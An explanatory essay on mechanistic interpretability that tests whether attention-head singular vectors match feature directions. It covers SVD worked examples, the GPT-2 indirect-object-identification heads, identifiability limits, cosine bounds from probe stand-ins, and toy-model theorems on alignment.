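# Testing whether a singular vector matches a feature when the feature's direction is unknown

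## Features, attention heads and singular vectors

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain what a neural network does in terms of its internal parts. For language models, much of this work involves finding the directions in which a model stores concepts, such as the fact that a word is a first name or that it has already occurred in the sentence. One proposed shortcut is to get those directions from the model's weights. Every attention head, the component that carries information from one word to another, has a matrix that determines where it attends. Linear algebra can split any matrix into pairs of directions called singular vectors. Several groups have reported that an attention head's singular vectors tend to match the directions of the concepts it responds to. In a small artificial model, researchers can check this by measuring the angle between a singular vector and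 a concept direction, because the concept directions are what *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) calls explicit parameters. In a trained language model, nobody knows the concept directions beforehand, so researchers have to test the idea by its consequences.

### The residual stream and its features

The models discussed here are transformers, the architecture behind nearly all current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one long vector of numbers for each. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this vector the residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding, and each layer adds its output to it. The token's activation at any depth is therefore the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. A component reads from the stream by projecting it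 onto certain directions and writes to it by adding a vector. If we rotated the whole stream, and rotated every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, the model would behave exactly as before. The coordinate axes therefore have no special status, and looking for concepts in the stream requires directions from some other source.

A feature, for present purposes, is a property of the input that the model represents and uses. Its feature direction is the vector that the model adds to a token's activation when the property is present. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, write an activation as a sum

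x = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …,

where w_i is the direction of feature i and f_i its strength in the token at hand. They found "feature" hard to define and considered three definitions without committing themselves to any. One of their examples bears directly on singular vectors, though. "Cat" and "car" are features, while "cat plus car" looks like a mixture of two, yet as vectors all three are equally good directions. A method that returns directions can return mixtures.

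Feature directions don't have to be orthogonal either. An n-dimensional space can hold at most n mutually orthogonal directions, but the number of *nearly* orthogonal ones grows exponentially with n. A network whose features are rarely active can therefore represent more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. The idea that each feature has one direction is an assumption, known as the linear representation hypothesis. A good deal of evidence supports it, but there are some known exceptions. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) mentions interpretable features with a more complicated geometry, and for some of these a small subspace has to replace the single direction.

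Researchers usually look for feature directions with probes or sparse autoencoders. A probe is a simple classifier, often linear, trained to predict a labelled property from activations. A successful probe shows that the property can be decoded from the activations, but doesn't show that the model uses it. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network trained to reconstruct activations as sums of a few learned directions, which researchers take as estimates of features. SAEs need no labels, but in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) object that they take a lot of compute to train and suggest that some of their failings may come from not accounting for the model's weights.

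### How a head scores a pair of tokens

An attention head updates one token, the query token, with information from the tokens up to and including it, the key tokens. Call the query token's activation r and a key token's activation s. The head's query weights W_Q turn r into a short vector, its key weights W_K turn s into another, and the attention score is their dot product. Leaving out corrections for bias terms and normalisation,

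score(r, s) = (W_Q r)ᵀ(W_K s) = rᵀΩs, with Ω = W_QᵀW_K.

Ω is the head's QK matrix. Softmax converts the scores into attention weights. The head divides each score by the square root of the dimension of the query and key vectors, exponentiates the result, and divides by the sum of these exponentials over all key tokens, so the weights are positive and add up to one. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the weights unchanged, so only differences between scores matter. The OV matrix, which is the product of the head's output and value weights, determines what information the head moves. Because this is separate from where the head attends, one can study where it attends through Ω alone.

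GPT-2 small, the 2019 model researchers have used for much of this work, has 12 layers of 12 attention heads. Its activations have 768 dimensions, but its query and key vectors have only 64. Each Ω is therefore a 768 by 768 matrix of rank at most 64. The score depends only on a 64-dimensional subspace of the activation on each side, and the other 704 dimensions don't affect it.

If we write r and s as sums of features, the score becomes a sum over pairs of features, one from each token. If feature i has strength f_i in the query token and feature j has strength g_j in the key token, the pair contributes f_i g_j (w_iᵀΩw_j). Many features will have no appreciable effect on a given head. The head's features of interest are those whose presence changes where it attends.

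### The singular value decomposition, by hand

The singular value decomposition (SVD) writes a matrix as a sum of simple terms,

Ω = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

The u_k are unit vectors perpendicular to one another, as are the v_k. The singular values σ_k are the strengths of the terms, and they are positive and in descending order. A head in GPT-2 small has up to 64 terms.

Two dimensions are enough to show what the terms do. Let Ω have the rows (12, 4) and (11, 12). The v_k are the eigenvectors of ΩᵀΩ, which has the rows (265, 180) and (180, 160). Its two eigenvalues must add up to 425 (the sum of the diagonal) and multiply to 10,000 (the determinant), so they are 400 and 25, and the singular values are the square roots, 20 and 5. An eigenvector (x, y) for 400 has to satisfy 265x + 180y = 400x, hence x : y = 4 : 3 and v₁ = (0.8, 0.6). At right angles to it lies v₂ = (0.6, −0.8). Multiplying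 each by Ω gives its partner:

- Ωv₁ = (12, 16) = 20 · (0.6, 0.8), so u₁ = (0.6, 0.8)
- Ωv₂ = (4, −3) = 5 · (0.8, −0.6), so u₂ = (0.8, −0.6)

The score of any pair of tokens is now

rᵀΩs = 20 (u₁ᵀr)(v₁ᵀs) + 5 (u₂ᵀr)(v₂ᵀs).

Each term is the product of σ_k, the query's component along u_k, and the key's component along v_k. Take a query token that contains both query directions, r = u₁ + u₂ = (1.4, 0.2). Its score with the key s = v₁ is 20 · 1 · 1 + 5 · 1 · 0 = 20, and its score with s = v₂ is 5. The query contains u₂ in both cases, but u₂ adds to the score only when the key contains v₂.

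Reversing the signs of u_k and v_k together leaves their term in the singular value decomposition unchanged, so a singular vector defines an axis but not which direction along it is positive. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) therefore treats the two directions along each axis as separate features to interpret.

There are many other ways to split the same matrix. The example also equals (1, 0)ᵀ(12, 4) + (0, 1)ᵀ(11, 12), which amounts to testing the query for its first coordinate and the key for (12, 4), then the query for its second coordinate and the key for (11, 12). Both splits give every pair of tokens the same score. The SVD stands out because its directions are orthogonal on both sides, but the algebra doesn't require a model's features to be orthogonal.

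### A task whose heads researchers already understand

To test whether a singular vector matches a feature, it helps to know in advance what the head is for. The usual source of such heads is indirect object identification (IOI), a task that Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, used to take GPT-2 small apart. The model has to supply the next word of a prompt like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". Over 100,000 sentences of this kind it preferred the right name to the wrong one 99.3% of the time. Wang and colleagues traced most of this ability to 26 attention heads, which they sorted by role. (A label such as 9.6 means layer 9, head 6, both counted from zero.)

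Duplicate-token heads, such as 3.0, act at the second "John". They attend to the first "John" and write a signal that the name is repeated, along with the position of its first occurrence. Previous-token heads (2.2 and 4.11) copy information about each token to the next one, here from the first "John" to "went". Induction heads (5.5 and 6.9) use that information to attend from the second "John" to "went", and they write much the same signal as the duplicate-token heads. The inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10) act at the final "to", where they attend to the second "John" and bring the signal to that position. Name mover heads (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) also act at the final "to". They attend to the names in the sentence and copy them into the prediction. The inhibition signal enters through their queries and shifts their attention from "John" to "Mary". When Wang and colleagues disabled all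 three name movers, backup heads took over and the model's margin for the right name shrank by only 5%, which complicates any test that works by removal.

We can say roughly what the feature of interest should be for the name movers. Wang and colleagues replaced the output of the inhibition heads with the output those heads gave on sentences whose names were reordered or changed. Let p be 1 when the position information is the original and −1 when it is reversed, and let t be 1, 0 or −1 when the information about the name is the original, random or swapped. The margin for the right name, measured in logits (the model's raw output scores), was about 2.31p + 0.99t. So the signal is mostly about position, something like "avoid the first name" or "avoid the second", and secondarily about which name it was. They could not establish exactly what the position signal consists of. *Reading Task Failure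 Off the Activations* (2026) still uses the task, partly because the answer is a single token and easy to score.

### The claim and what it would be worth

The claim under test is that a head's features of interest lie along its singular vectors. Franco and colleagues call this singular vector–feature alignment (the word has nothing to do here with aligning AI to human values) and define it by cosine similarity. For a singular vector u_k and a feature direction w, that is

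|cos(u_k, w)| = |u_kᵀw| / ‖w‖,

with the absolute value because the sign of u_k is arbitrary, and with v_k in place of u_k for features of the key token. The result is 1 when the two lie on the same line and 0 when they are at right angles. The definition asks for a "high" value and sets no cut-off. Chance does give a floor: in 768 dimensions two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.04, and the best match among 64 random directions comes to about 0.1. A feature that occupies a small subspace can also count as aligned, if a few singular vectors span it.

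Franco and colleagues find it surprising that any singular vector should match a feature at all. They also find it surprising that several features should match several singular vectors, because singular vectors are orthogonal to each other, so the features would have to be nearly orthogonal too, while superposition is supposed to make feature directions overlap. Their alignment hypothesis assumes that the features of interest lie along the singular vectors and that all other features are nearly orthogonal to them.

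In 2021 Elhage and colleagues hoped that "the right kind of matrix decomposition" would make head matrices easier to read, and a February 2023 note on the same work points to Millidge and colleagues, who had looked for interpretable directions in the SVD of a model's weights. That early work dealt with OV matrices and with MLP layers, which process each token by itself. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, found that the inhibition heads of GPT-2 small pass their signal to name mover 9.9 largely through one or two singular directions of their OV matrices. Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, turned to QK matrices and found that a few singular vector pairs often account for an attention score. Ahmad, Joshi and Modi followed with *Beyond Components* (2025). By February 2026, *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits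 in Language Models* treated the match between singular vectors and features as an established tendency and built a tracing method on it. Franco and colleagues remark that these studies relied on alignment without explaining in detail why or when it should occur.

If the claim holds, a researcher can get a short list of candidate features from the weights alone. For GPT-2 small, the list has 64 pairs of directions per head, or 9,216 pairs across all 144 heads. The calculation is routine and requires no labels or extra network to train. The researcher can then project the activations from a single run of the model onto these directions to see which candidates are present in a given prompt. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* already takes a similar approach. It uses the top three singular vectors on the query, key, output and value sides of every head,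 in both signs, and automatically generates an explanation for each candidate from the text that activates it most. This gives 12,288 candidates for a model with 512 heads. However, a random matrix of the same size also has singular vectors and would yield just as many candidates.

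## Why the match cannot be measured directly in a trained model

Checking one of these candidates directly would require measuring the cosine similarity between the singular vector and the feature's direction, which is unknown in a trained model. Franco and colleagues, who argue that singular vectors align with features, acknowledge that in a real model nobody can conclusively establish that a singular vector matches a particular feature without already knowing how the model represents that feature.

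### One of the two vectors is missing

We can calculate the singular vector u_k from the weights as precisely as we like, but we usually don't know the feature direction w. Training produces weights, and running the model on text produces activations, but neither includes a list of features and their directions. The only directions we know in advance are the few stored in the weights, such as GPT-2's token and position embeddings.

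Activations alone don't determine the features. The activation (1.4, 0.2) is the sum of (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6), each with strength 1, but it is also the sum of (1, 0) with strength 1.4 and (0, 1) with strength 0.2. More activations alone don't help, because any invertible remixing of the directions reproduces all of them if the strengths are remixed by the inverse. Choosing between the two descriptions requires an assumption about the strengths, for instance that they are sparse, meaning that only a few features are active at a time. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, describe this as a problem of identifiability, meaning whether the available evidence is enough to determine one answer, and add that sparsity is a useful assumption but doesn't guarantee a unique answer.

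A head's behaviour doesn't determine w either. Let n be a vector in the 704 dimensions of the query token's activation that don't affect the attention scores of a head in GPT-2 small. Features with directions w and w + n then get the same attention score with every key. If w = u₁ and n has length 2, the cosine with u₁ is 1 for w and 1/√5, or about 0.45, for w + n. Knowing exactly how the head responds to a feature is therefore not enough to calculate the cosine.

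Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, make a similar argument about a model's output. Researchers add a steering vector to activations to push the output towards some trait, such as politeness. If the later layers are insensitive to a direction, adding it to the steering vector leaves the output unchanged to a first approximation, so infinitely many vectors have the same effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath also built two steering vectors by different methods for each of five traits in two models. The cosine between the vectors in each pair ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet their effects on the output were similar. The experiment is less convincing than the mathematics, since two vectors will also have similar effects if neither has much effect.

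### Every stand-in is an estimate

In place of w, researchers can use a direction estimated from activations, such as one found by a probe. But as Joshi and colleagues point out, a probe that classifies sentiment with 95% accuracy doesn't identify *the* sentiment direction. Many other directions may classify it about as well, and the probe may be detecting something that is only correlated with sentiment.

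SAE directions have the same weakness. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) note in *Sparse but Wrong* that we can't tell whether an SAE has learned the right features without knowing the language model's true features, and they show that a badly chosen sparsity setting makes the SAE mix correlated features. Franco and colleagues also had to rely on SAE directions to study how unevenly GPT-2's features are spread.

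A third option is the difference of means, which is the average activation on texts that express a concept minus the average on texts that express its opposite. Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026), in *From Stories to Features*, calculated such vectors for 1,036 pairs of opposites, using stories that language models had written. Vectors calculated from only eight stories on each side classified new stories well, with a median AUROC between 0.81 and 0.93 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). But two vectors for the same pair, calculated from separate sets of eight stories per side, had a cosine of only 0.39 to 0.47, so a vector can evidently classify well even when its direction still depends heavily on which stories were used.

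With 1,000 stories on each side, the method gives nearly the same vector each time, and vectors from two separate halves of the stories agree at 0.994 or better. That vector still may not be the model's feature direction, because it will include anything else that consistently distinguishes the two sets of stories. Scherbakov and colleagues found that the same concept can also yield different vectors when paired with different opposites, so its name alone doesn't specify a direction.

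### How far a stand-in can mislead

Suppose we have a probe direction p in place of the feature direction w. Let a be the cosine between p and w, and b the cosine between p and the singular vector u. Take all three vectors to have length 1, with signs chosen so that a and b are positive. We can split u and w into a part along p and a part perpendicular to it:

u = bp + √(1−b²) e

w = ap + √(1−a²) g

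Here e and g are unit vectors perpendicular to p. Multiplying out gives

uᵀw = ab + √((1−a²)(1−b²)) · eᵀg.

We know nothing about eᵀg except that it lies between −1 and 1. The true cosine between singular vector and feature therefore lies between

ab − √((1−a²)(1−b²)) and ab + √((1−a²)(1−b²)).

*A Triangle Inequality for Cosine Similarity* (Schubert, 2021) derives the same limits from the angles between the vectors and shows that they are as tight as possible.

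The range is wide even for a good probe. With a = 0.9 and b = 0.8, the true cosine could be anywhere from 0.46 to 0.98. In angles, the probe is 26° from the feature and 37° from the singular vector, so the singular vector could be anywhere from 11° to 63° from the feature. The lower limit on the cosine is above zero only if a² + b² is greater than 1. Two cosines of 0.7 fall just short of that, so the singular vector could still be at right angles to the feature. A poor match with the probe doesn't rule out a close match with the feature. If a = 0.7 and b = 0.3, the true cosine could be as high as 0.89.

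These extreme cases are unlikely if the errors e and g are unrelated, because two unrelated directions in 768 dimensions are nearly perpendicular. The true cosine would then be close to ab, or 0.72 in the example. But the errors may well be related. Suppose a model has two overlapping features with directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). To detect the first without reacting to the second, a component has to read along (0.8, −0.6), which is perpendicular to the second. A good probe would learn this read direction, and so would a head that attends to the first feature. The probe and the singular vector would then match perfectly, although each has a cosine of only 0.8 with the feature. In general, when b = 1, the true cosine is a.

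In practice nobody knows a. Comparing two stand-ins for it can show that at least one is poor, since two directions that are far apart can't both be close to the feature. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) compares two difference-of-means vectors, built from different kinds of data, that should make a model's written reasoning more faithful. Their cosine was 0.80 in one model, 0.26 in another and −0.01 in a third. If the third model has a single direction for this feature, at least one of the two vectors has a cosine of about 0.70 or less with it.

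Other stand-ins agree much more closely. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) compares difference of means with a method based on principal components, across 17 concepts and six models. The two directions had a cosine of at least 0.99 in 111 of 204 comparisons and below 0.90 in only 26. But both methods used the same pairs of activations, so any bias in those pairs would affect both, which is why agreement between stand-ins is weaker evidence than disagreement.

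### Making the match true by definition

If we define the feature as whatever property makes u_kᵀr large, and take u_k as its direction, the cosine is 1 for every singular vector in the model. It would also be 1 for every singular vector of a matrix of random numbers, so it is not evidence of anything the model has learned.

Circular reasoning is harder to notice when it has more steps. A researcher might label tokens by whether they have a large component along u_k, train a probe on these labels, and find that the probe's direction is close to u_k. This result is almost guaranteed because the labels came from u_k. Or the researcher might look at the tokens with the largest components, decide that most of them are dates, and conclude that the head has a singular vector for dates. But the researcher chose this concept to fit the vector, so showing that the description holds would take new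 examples.

To avoid this, researchers have to specify the feature without using the singular vectors. In the indirect object task, for example, they can label prompts by which name occurs twice before they look at any projections. Franco and colleagues cite studies in which directions taken from singular vectors were interpretable and affected a model's performance. This evidence isn't circular, because the directions could have been meaningless or had no effect. But it supports alignment only if directions that don't match a feature would have been less interpretable or had less effect.

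### What counts as a feature

Whether a singular vector matches a feature also depends on what we mean by "feature". The word could mean anything a probe can decode from the activations, anything the model uses, or only what a person would recognise as a concept.

What a probe can decode from a layer can differ from what the model uses there. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studies vision transformers that count objects. In the middle layers, replacing the activations of the tokens that represent the objects changed the model's answer, even though probes recovered little of the count. In the last layer, probes could read the count accurately from those tokens, but replacing their activations no longer changed the answer. A singular vector that matched the last-layer probe would therefore be a success if "feature" means what a probe can decode, but a false alarm if it means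 what the model uses.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found a similar gap in language models. They split a probe for true and false statements into SAE directions and removed different groups of them to see which affected the model's behaviour. The directions closest to the probe were not necessarily the ones the model used. A high cosine between a singular vector and a probe therefore can't establish that the vector matches a feature in the causal sense, even if the probe is very accurate.

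If a feature must also have a human meaning, the answer changes again. A singular vector that perfectly matched the position signal behind GPT-2 small's name movers would match something the model uses, but we might not be able to name it, since Wang and colleagues couldn't work out exactly what the signal consists of. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) allows for concepts that have no natural description in human terms. It requires a feature to be both predictive of its concept and causally relevant to it, which is close to how Franco and colleagues use the word. It also warns that a direction which steers a model towards or away from refusing requests may not be the only way the model represents refusal. If a concept occupies a subspace, two probes can find different directions in it and both be partly right, so there is no single w to compare the singular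 vector with.

### What an indirect test can show

Asking for a direct measurement may seem unreasonable. Geologists have never seen the Earth's core, but they are confident that part of it is liquid because of how earthquake waves travel through the planet. Interpretability researchers have better access to what they study, since they can read every weight, change any activation and run the model again.

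Geologists can infer that Earth's outer core is liquid without observing it directly, because a solid core would produce different seismic waves. Alignment can also be tested indirectly, but the test needs an outcome that we should expect if singular vectors match features and should not expect otherwise. Joshi and colleagues apply this standard to research that judges an interpretation by its success on practical tasks. They argue that success supports a claim about the inside of a model only when it rules out other internal explanations that would have succeeded on the same task.

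One rival explanation is that the method would produce the same finding in a network that had learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes testing this by applying the method to a copy of the network with randomised weights. If the finding also appears there, it isn't evidence of anything the network learned in training.

Bayes' rule puts a number on how much a result favours one hypothesis H over a rival R. The odds after seeing a result E are

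P(H | E) / P(R | E) = [P(E | H) / P(E | R)] × [P(H) / P(R)].

The first bracketed term is the likelihood ratio. If the result is equally likely under H and R, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change, however striking the result is.

For example, one prediction is that a few singular vector terms supply most of a head's attention score. Franco and colleagues call this sparse attention decomposition. Alignment could explain it, but so could a few very large singular values, whatever their singular vectors represent. It would also happen if the head detected a feature along a tilted read direction, like (0.8, −0.6) above. The first two rows of the table give invented probabilities for two results: that a few terms dominate the score, and that they no longer dominate it when we rotate the singular vectors at random but keep the singular values.

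| | Alignment | A few large singular values | Tilted read direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a few terms dominate | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Chance that rotation stops this | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Chance of both results | 0.81 | 0.06 | 0.81 |
| Probability before the tests | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Probability after both results | 48% | 4% | 48% |

(The third row multiplies the first two, which assumes that under each explanation the two results are independent.)

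Finding that a few terms dominate favours alignment over large singular values by only 1.5 to 1. The rotation result favours alignment by a further factor of 9, which nearly rules out large singular values as the explanation. Even after both results, though, alignment is still no more likely than a tilted read direction. If the head has just one term, σuvᵀ, that term supplies the whole score whether u lies along the feature or at 60° to it. A test that separates these two explanations has to depend on the feature direction itself, for instance through the vector that earlier layers write when the feature is present.

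The 0.9 for alignment in the first row may also be too high. A head that responds to many features at once could need many terms even if every feature lay along a singular vector, and Franco and colleagues suggest this may be why some heads don't show the pattern. But the more often many terms are needed despite alignment, the less a finding that a few terms dominate supports alignment. If the 0.9 fell to 0.6, that finding would no longer favour alignment over large singular values.

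## What alignment looks like in a toy model with known features

The feature directions in a toy model are known, so we can compare singular vectors with them directly. Franco and colleagues built such a model to find out whether training aligns the two. The model also shows when a head instead detects a feature along a tilted read direction, a possibility that the tests in the last example couldn't distinguish from alignment.

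### The model

The starting point is the autoencoder that Elhage, Hume and colleagues used to study superposition. It represents N features in D dimensions, where N is usually larger than D. Each token contains each feature with probability p, independently of the others and at a random strength between 0 and 1. The token's vector r is the sum of its features' directions w_i, each multiplied by its strength. The autoencoder estimates the strengths from r as ReLU(Wᵀr + b), where W has the w_i as its columns, b is a trainable offset, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The reconstruction loss is the squared error of these estimates. Overlapping features raise it because the presence of one disturbs the estimate of the other. The w_i are trainable, so training can move the features to reduce the overlap.

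Franco and colleagues added an attention head with query and key matrices of H rows each, which scores a query token against m key tokens. A table T sets the attention it should produce. If the query token contains feature i at strength f_i and the key token contains feature j at strength g_j, the pair adds T_ij f_i g_j to the target score (the "target logit"). The attention loss is the cross-entropy between the head's attention weights and those that the target scores would give. Training minimises

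L = L_recon + λ L_attn,

adjusting the features and the head together. The table determines which features are of interest to the head but says nothing about directions, so any match between singular vectors and features has to come from training.

### What training produces

Without the head, 20 features in 10 dimensions settle into ten pairs of opposite directions, one pair per dimension. This arrangement is isotropic, meaning the features spread evenly over the space and WWᵀ is a multiple of the identity.

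In the simplest run with a head, a single entry of T is nonzero, so the head should attend when the query token contains one feature and the key token contains another. After training, Ω has only one large singular value. Its left singular vector lies along the query feature and its right singular vector along the key feature. These two features are perpendicular to the other 18, which share the remaining eight dimensions.

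A larger run had 100 features in 50 dimensions and 20 pairs of interest, with target scores declining from 26 to 7. All 40 features of interest lined up with singular vectors, and the singular values were in the same order as the target scores. The 40 features were perpendicular to the rest, which left about ten dimensions for the other 60.

Franco and colleagues then varied the settings one at a time, starting from a default of 20 features, 10 dimensions, four key tokens and four pairs with targets of 24, 21, 18 and 15. The default p was 0.52, so a typical token contained about ten features and rarely just one. Alignment held for 10 to 30 features, head dimensions from 10 down to 4, values of λ spanning two orders of magnitude, several context lengths and five random seeds. It also held as p fell from 1 to about 0.038. Below that, the head didn't learn the pairs because they were too rare.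 At p = 0.02, fewer than 1% of inputs contain a given pair. Many features of a language model are probably even rarer, but language models also train on much more text than the 10 to 80 million key tokens in these runs, so the same threshold doesn't apply to them.

All of these runs paired features one to one and gave each pair a different target, and both choices favour alignment. Suppose instead that a query feature x should attend equally to two perpendicular key features, y₁ and y₂. The natural solution is Ω = x(y₁ + y₂)ᵀ, whose right singular vector is at 45° to both key features. This vector matches neither of the two features that the autoencoder represents, even if we say that the head treats "y₁ or y₂" as a single feature. Equal targets are also a problem because, if two terms of Ω have the same singular value, we can rotate their singular vectors within the plane they span and get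 an equally valid decomposition, so they don't have to align with the features. The gap between targets doesn't have to be wide, though, since neighbouring targets in the large run differed by only 1.

Many current language models also use rotary position encoding, which GPT-2 does not. It rotates pairs of coordinates of the query and key vectors by angles proportional to the token's position, some pairs quickly and others slowly. The score then depends on the distance between the tokens, so the head has a different QK matrix for each distance. In a preliminary study, Franco and colleagues trained the toy model with this encoding over 16 positions. Three feature pairs had fixed targets, and a fourth had a target that rose and fell with distance. The singular vectors of the QK matrix for distance zero matched all four pairs. Training had placed the fixed pairs in slowly rotating coordinates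 and the fourth in coordinates that rotate at the same frequency as its target. The test was made easier by the choice of that frequency, which was exactly one of the five available to the head. A feature with a more complicated dependence on distance might have to spread over several frequencies.

### The order in which pairs align

Another run, with 20 features and four pairs, shows how the match develops. The query feature with the highest target hardly moves, and the first left singular vector turns until it aligns with that feature at around step 1,500. The second left singular vector keeps shifting until about step 4,000. Then the second query feature also moves abruptly, towards a direction perpendicular to the first query feature. The remaining pairs follow in order of their targets.

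Simpler networks can also learn the strongest component first. Barez and colleagues describe theoretical work on deep linear networks, which multiply their input by one matrix after another and can learn the singular modes of the correlations between input and output at different rates. It is not yet settled how far this explains why attention heads specialise in realistic transformers.

*Specialization of softmax attention heads* (Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová, 2026) provides a closer parallel by analysing a softmax attention layer simple enough to solve mathematically. One token in each sequence carries a signal made of a few hidden directions, and the heads have to find it. All the heads first align with the average signal, then separate and align with further directions after a delay that grows with the logarithm of the dimension. In a simulation with 10,000 dimensions and two hidden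 directions, the heads began to learn the constant direction at about time 1 and the other, whose sign varied, at about time 10. Because the hidden directions are fixed, the model supports the account of how a head's weights move but has no bearing on whether features also move.

In the toy model, only one attention head and one autoencoder influence each feature's direction. In a trained language model, dozens of heads and MLP layers may use the same feature, so its direction can't change to fit one of them without affecting the others.

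### Theorem 1: the direction a head reads along

For a single pair of interest, Franco and colleagues derived the singular vectors mathematically. Let x₁, …, x_N be the features that can occur in the query token and y₁, …, y_N those that can occur in the key tokens, all of length 1. The feature Gram matrix

Σ_X = x₁x₁ᵀ + x₂x₂ᵀ + … + x_N x_Nᵀ

describes how the query features spread over the space, and Σ_Y does the same for the key features. The head should attend when x₁ meets y₁. Theorem 1 states that the attention loss then has a single minimum,

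Ω* = α (Σ_X⁻¹x₁)(Σ_Y⁻¹y₁)ᵀ,

where α is a positive constant. This matrix has rank 1, so its only singular vectors are u₁ ∝ Σ_X⁻¹x₁ and v₁ ∝ Σ_Y⁻¹y₁.

The proof treats the head as a student that learns from the attention weights of a teacher with QK matrix Ω_T. The loss is smallest when the student's weights equal the teacher's on every input. Two sets of scores give the same softmax weights only if they differ by a constant, so for every query r and every two keys s_j and s₁,

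rᵀ(Ω − Ω_T)(s_j − s₁) = 0.

If Σ_X and Σ_Y are invertible, the possible queries and the possible differences between keys each span the whole space, so only Ω = Ω_T satisfies the equation for every query and every difference.

This argument would work for any teacher matrix. Franco and colleagues defined theirs as α(Σ_X⁻¹x₁)(Σ_Y⁻¹y₁)ᵀ, which fixes the rank-1 form and both singular vectors before the student starts to learn. The theorem proves that the attention weights determine Ω uniquely. Anything it implies about features comes from the choice of teacher, so that choice needs its own justification.

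Ideally, x_iᵀΩy_j would be 1 for the pair of interest and 0 for every other pair. When the other features span the whole space, no matrix can achieve this, because no direction is perpendicular to all of them. The teacher is a reasonable substitute because it is the closest matrix in the least-squares sense, but it can still be far from the ideal. With 20 features in ten opposite pairs, Σ_X is twice the identity, so projecting onto Σ_X⁻¹x₁ gives ½ for x₁ and −½ for its opposite, instead of 1 and 0. The discrepancy disappears once x₁ and y₁ are perpendicular to all other features, as they are at the end of the toy runs. Those runs used the target table T instead of this teacher, so they are separate evidence that training reaches the same result.

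If both sets of features are isotropic, Σ_X and Σ_Y are multiples of the identity, so the singular vectors lie exactly along x₁ and y₁. This is Corollary 1.

### A head can detect a feature without matching it

Two features in a plane are enough to see what happens without isotropy. Let x₁ = (1, 0), and let x₂ = (0.5, 0.866) be at 60° to it. Then Σ_X has the rows (1.25, 0.433) and (0.433, 0.75), and

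Σ_X⁻¹x₁ = (1, −0.577).

This is the head's read direction. Like the tilted read direction in the earlier example, it is perpendicular to the other feature, x₂. It is 30° from x₁, a cosine of 0.87. Projecting a token f₁x₁ + f₂x₂ onto it gives exactly f₁, whereas projecting onto x₁ would give f₁ + 0.5f₂. For two features at an angle θ, the cosine between the read direction and the feature direction is sin θ, which is 0.98 at 80° but only 0.5 at 30°.

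Conversely, a singular vector can match a feature perfectly while the head detects that feature poorly. Three features at 120° to one another are isotropic, so the read direction for x₁ is x₁ itself, but each of the other two features changes the reading by half as much as x₁ does, in the opposite direction.

If we know Σ_X, we can undo the tilt. Multiplying (1, −0.577) by Σ_X gives (1, 0), which is x₁. This is called anti-whitening, and in a trained model we have to estimate Σ_X from activations. Neuroimaging researchers apply the same step to classifiers trained to decode brain activity. *An Examination of Task‐Evoked fMRI Data Processing in Functional Connectivity* explains that the classifier's weights w don't show where the signal comes from, because they also reflect correlations among the inputs. Multiplying the weights by the inputs' covariance matrix, a rule due to Haufe and colleagues,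 gives the underlying pattern.

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, compared two estimates of a concept's direction in image classifiers. They added known concepts to images, such as a timestamp on photographs of skin lesions or extra brightness in X-rays of hands, and took the resulting change in the network's activation as the true direction. One estimate was the weights of a linear classifier. The other was what they call a pattern, which is the difference of means when a concept is either present or absent. Across three datasets and all 13 convolutional layers of one network, the pattern was closer to the true direction, while the classifier was better at separating images with the concept from images without it. The comparison somewhat favors the pattern because the true direction is also a difference of activations. But so is a feature direction, and training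 pushes an attention head to separate tokens much as it pushes the classifier to separate images.

The geometry gets worse when both overlapping features are of interest to the head. Let x₁ pair with y₁ = (1, 0) and x₂ with y₂ = (0, 1), with equal targets. The QK matrix

Ω = (1, −0.577)ᵀ(1, 0) + (0, 1.155)ᵀ(0, 1)

scores both pairs at exactly 1 and both mismatches at 0. Its left singular vectors, though, lie along x₁ − x₂ and x₁ + x₂, and its right singular vectors along y₁ − y₂ and y₁ + y₂. The head works perfectly, and every one of its singular vectors is a mixture, like "cat plus car". Even the key features, which are perpendicular to each other, have a cosine of only 0.71 with the nearest singular vector. Doubling the first target helps, since the top singular vectors then have a cosine of 0.96 with y₁ and 0.80 with x₁. With several features of interest, then, alignment depends on whether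 training moves them apart.

### Theorem 3: why the features move apart

Theorem 3 holds the QK matrix fixed and lets the features move. It considers two query features and two key features, with the first pair already on the top singular vectors. The second pair, x₂ and y₂, can turn freely. The loss is the attention loss plus a penalty for overlap, (μ/2)(y₂ᵀy₁)². The theorem limits the overlap at the minimum:

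|y₂ᵀy₁| ≤ √(2δ/μ),

where δ is the extra attention loss that the head would incur if y₂ had to be perpendicular to y₁. The proof compares the best solution with a perpendicular one. The best solution can't have a higher total loss, so its penalty can't exceed what it saves in attention loss. For example, if δ = 0.02 and μ = 4, the overlap is at most 0.1. If a perpendicular y₂ costs nothing extra, the overlap is zero.

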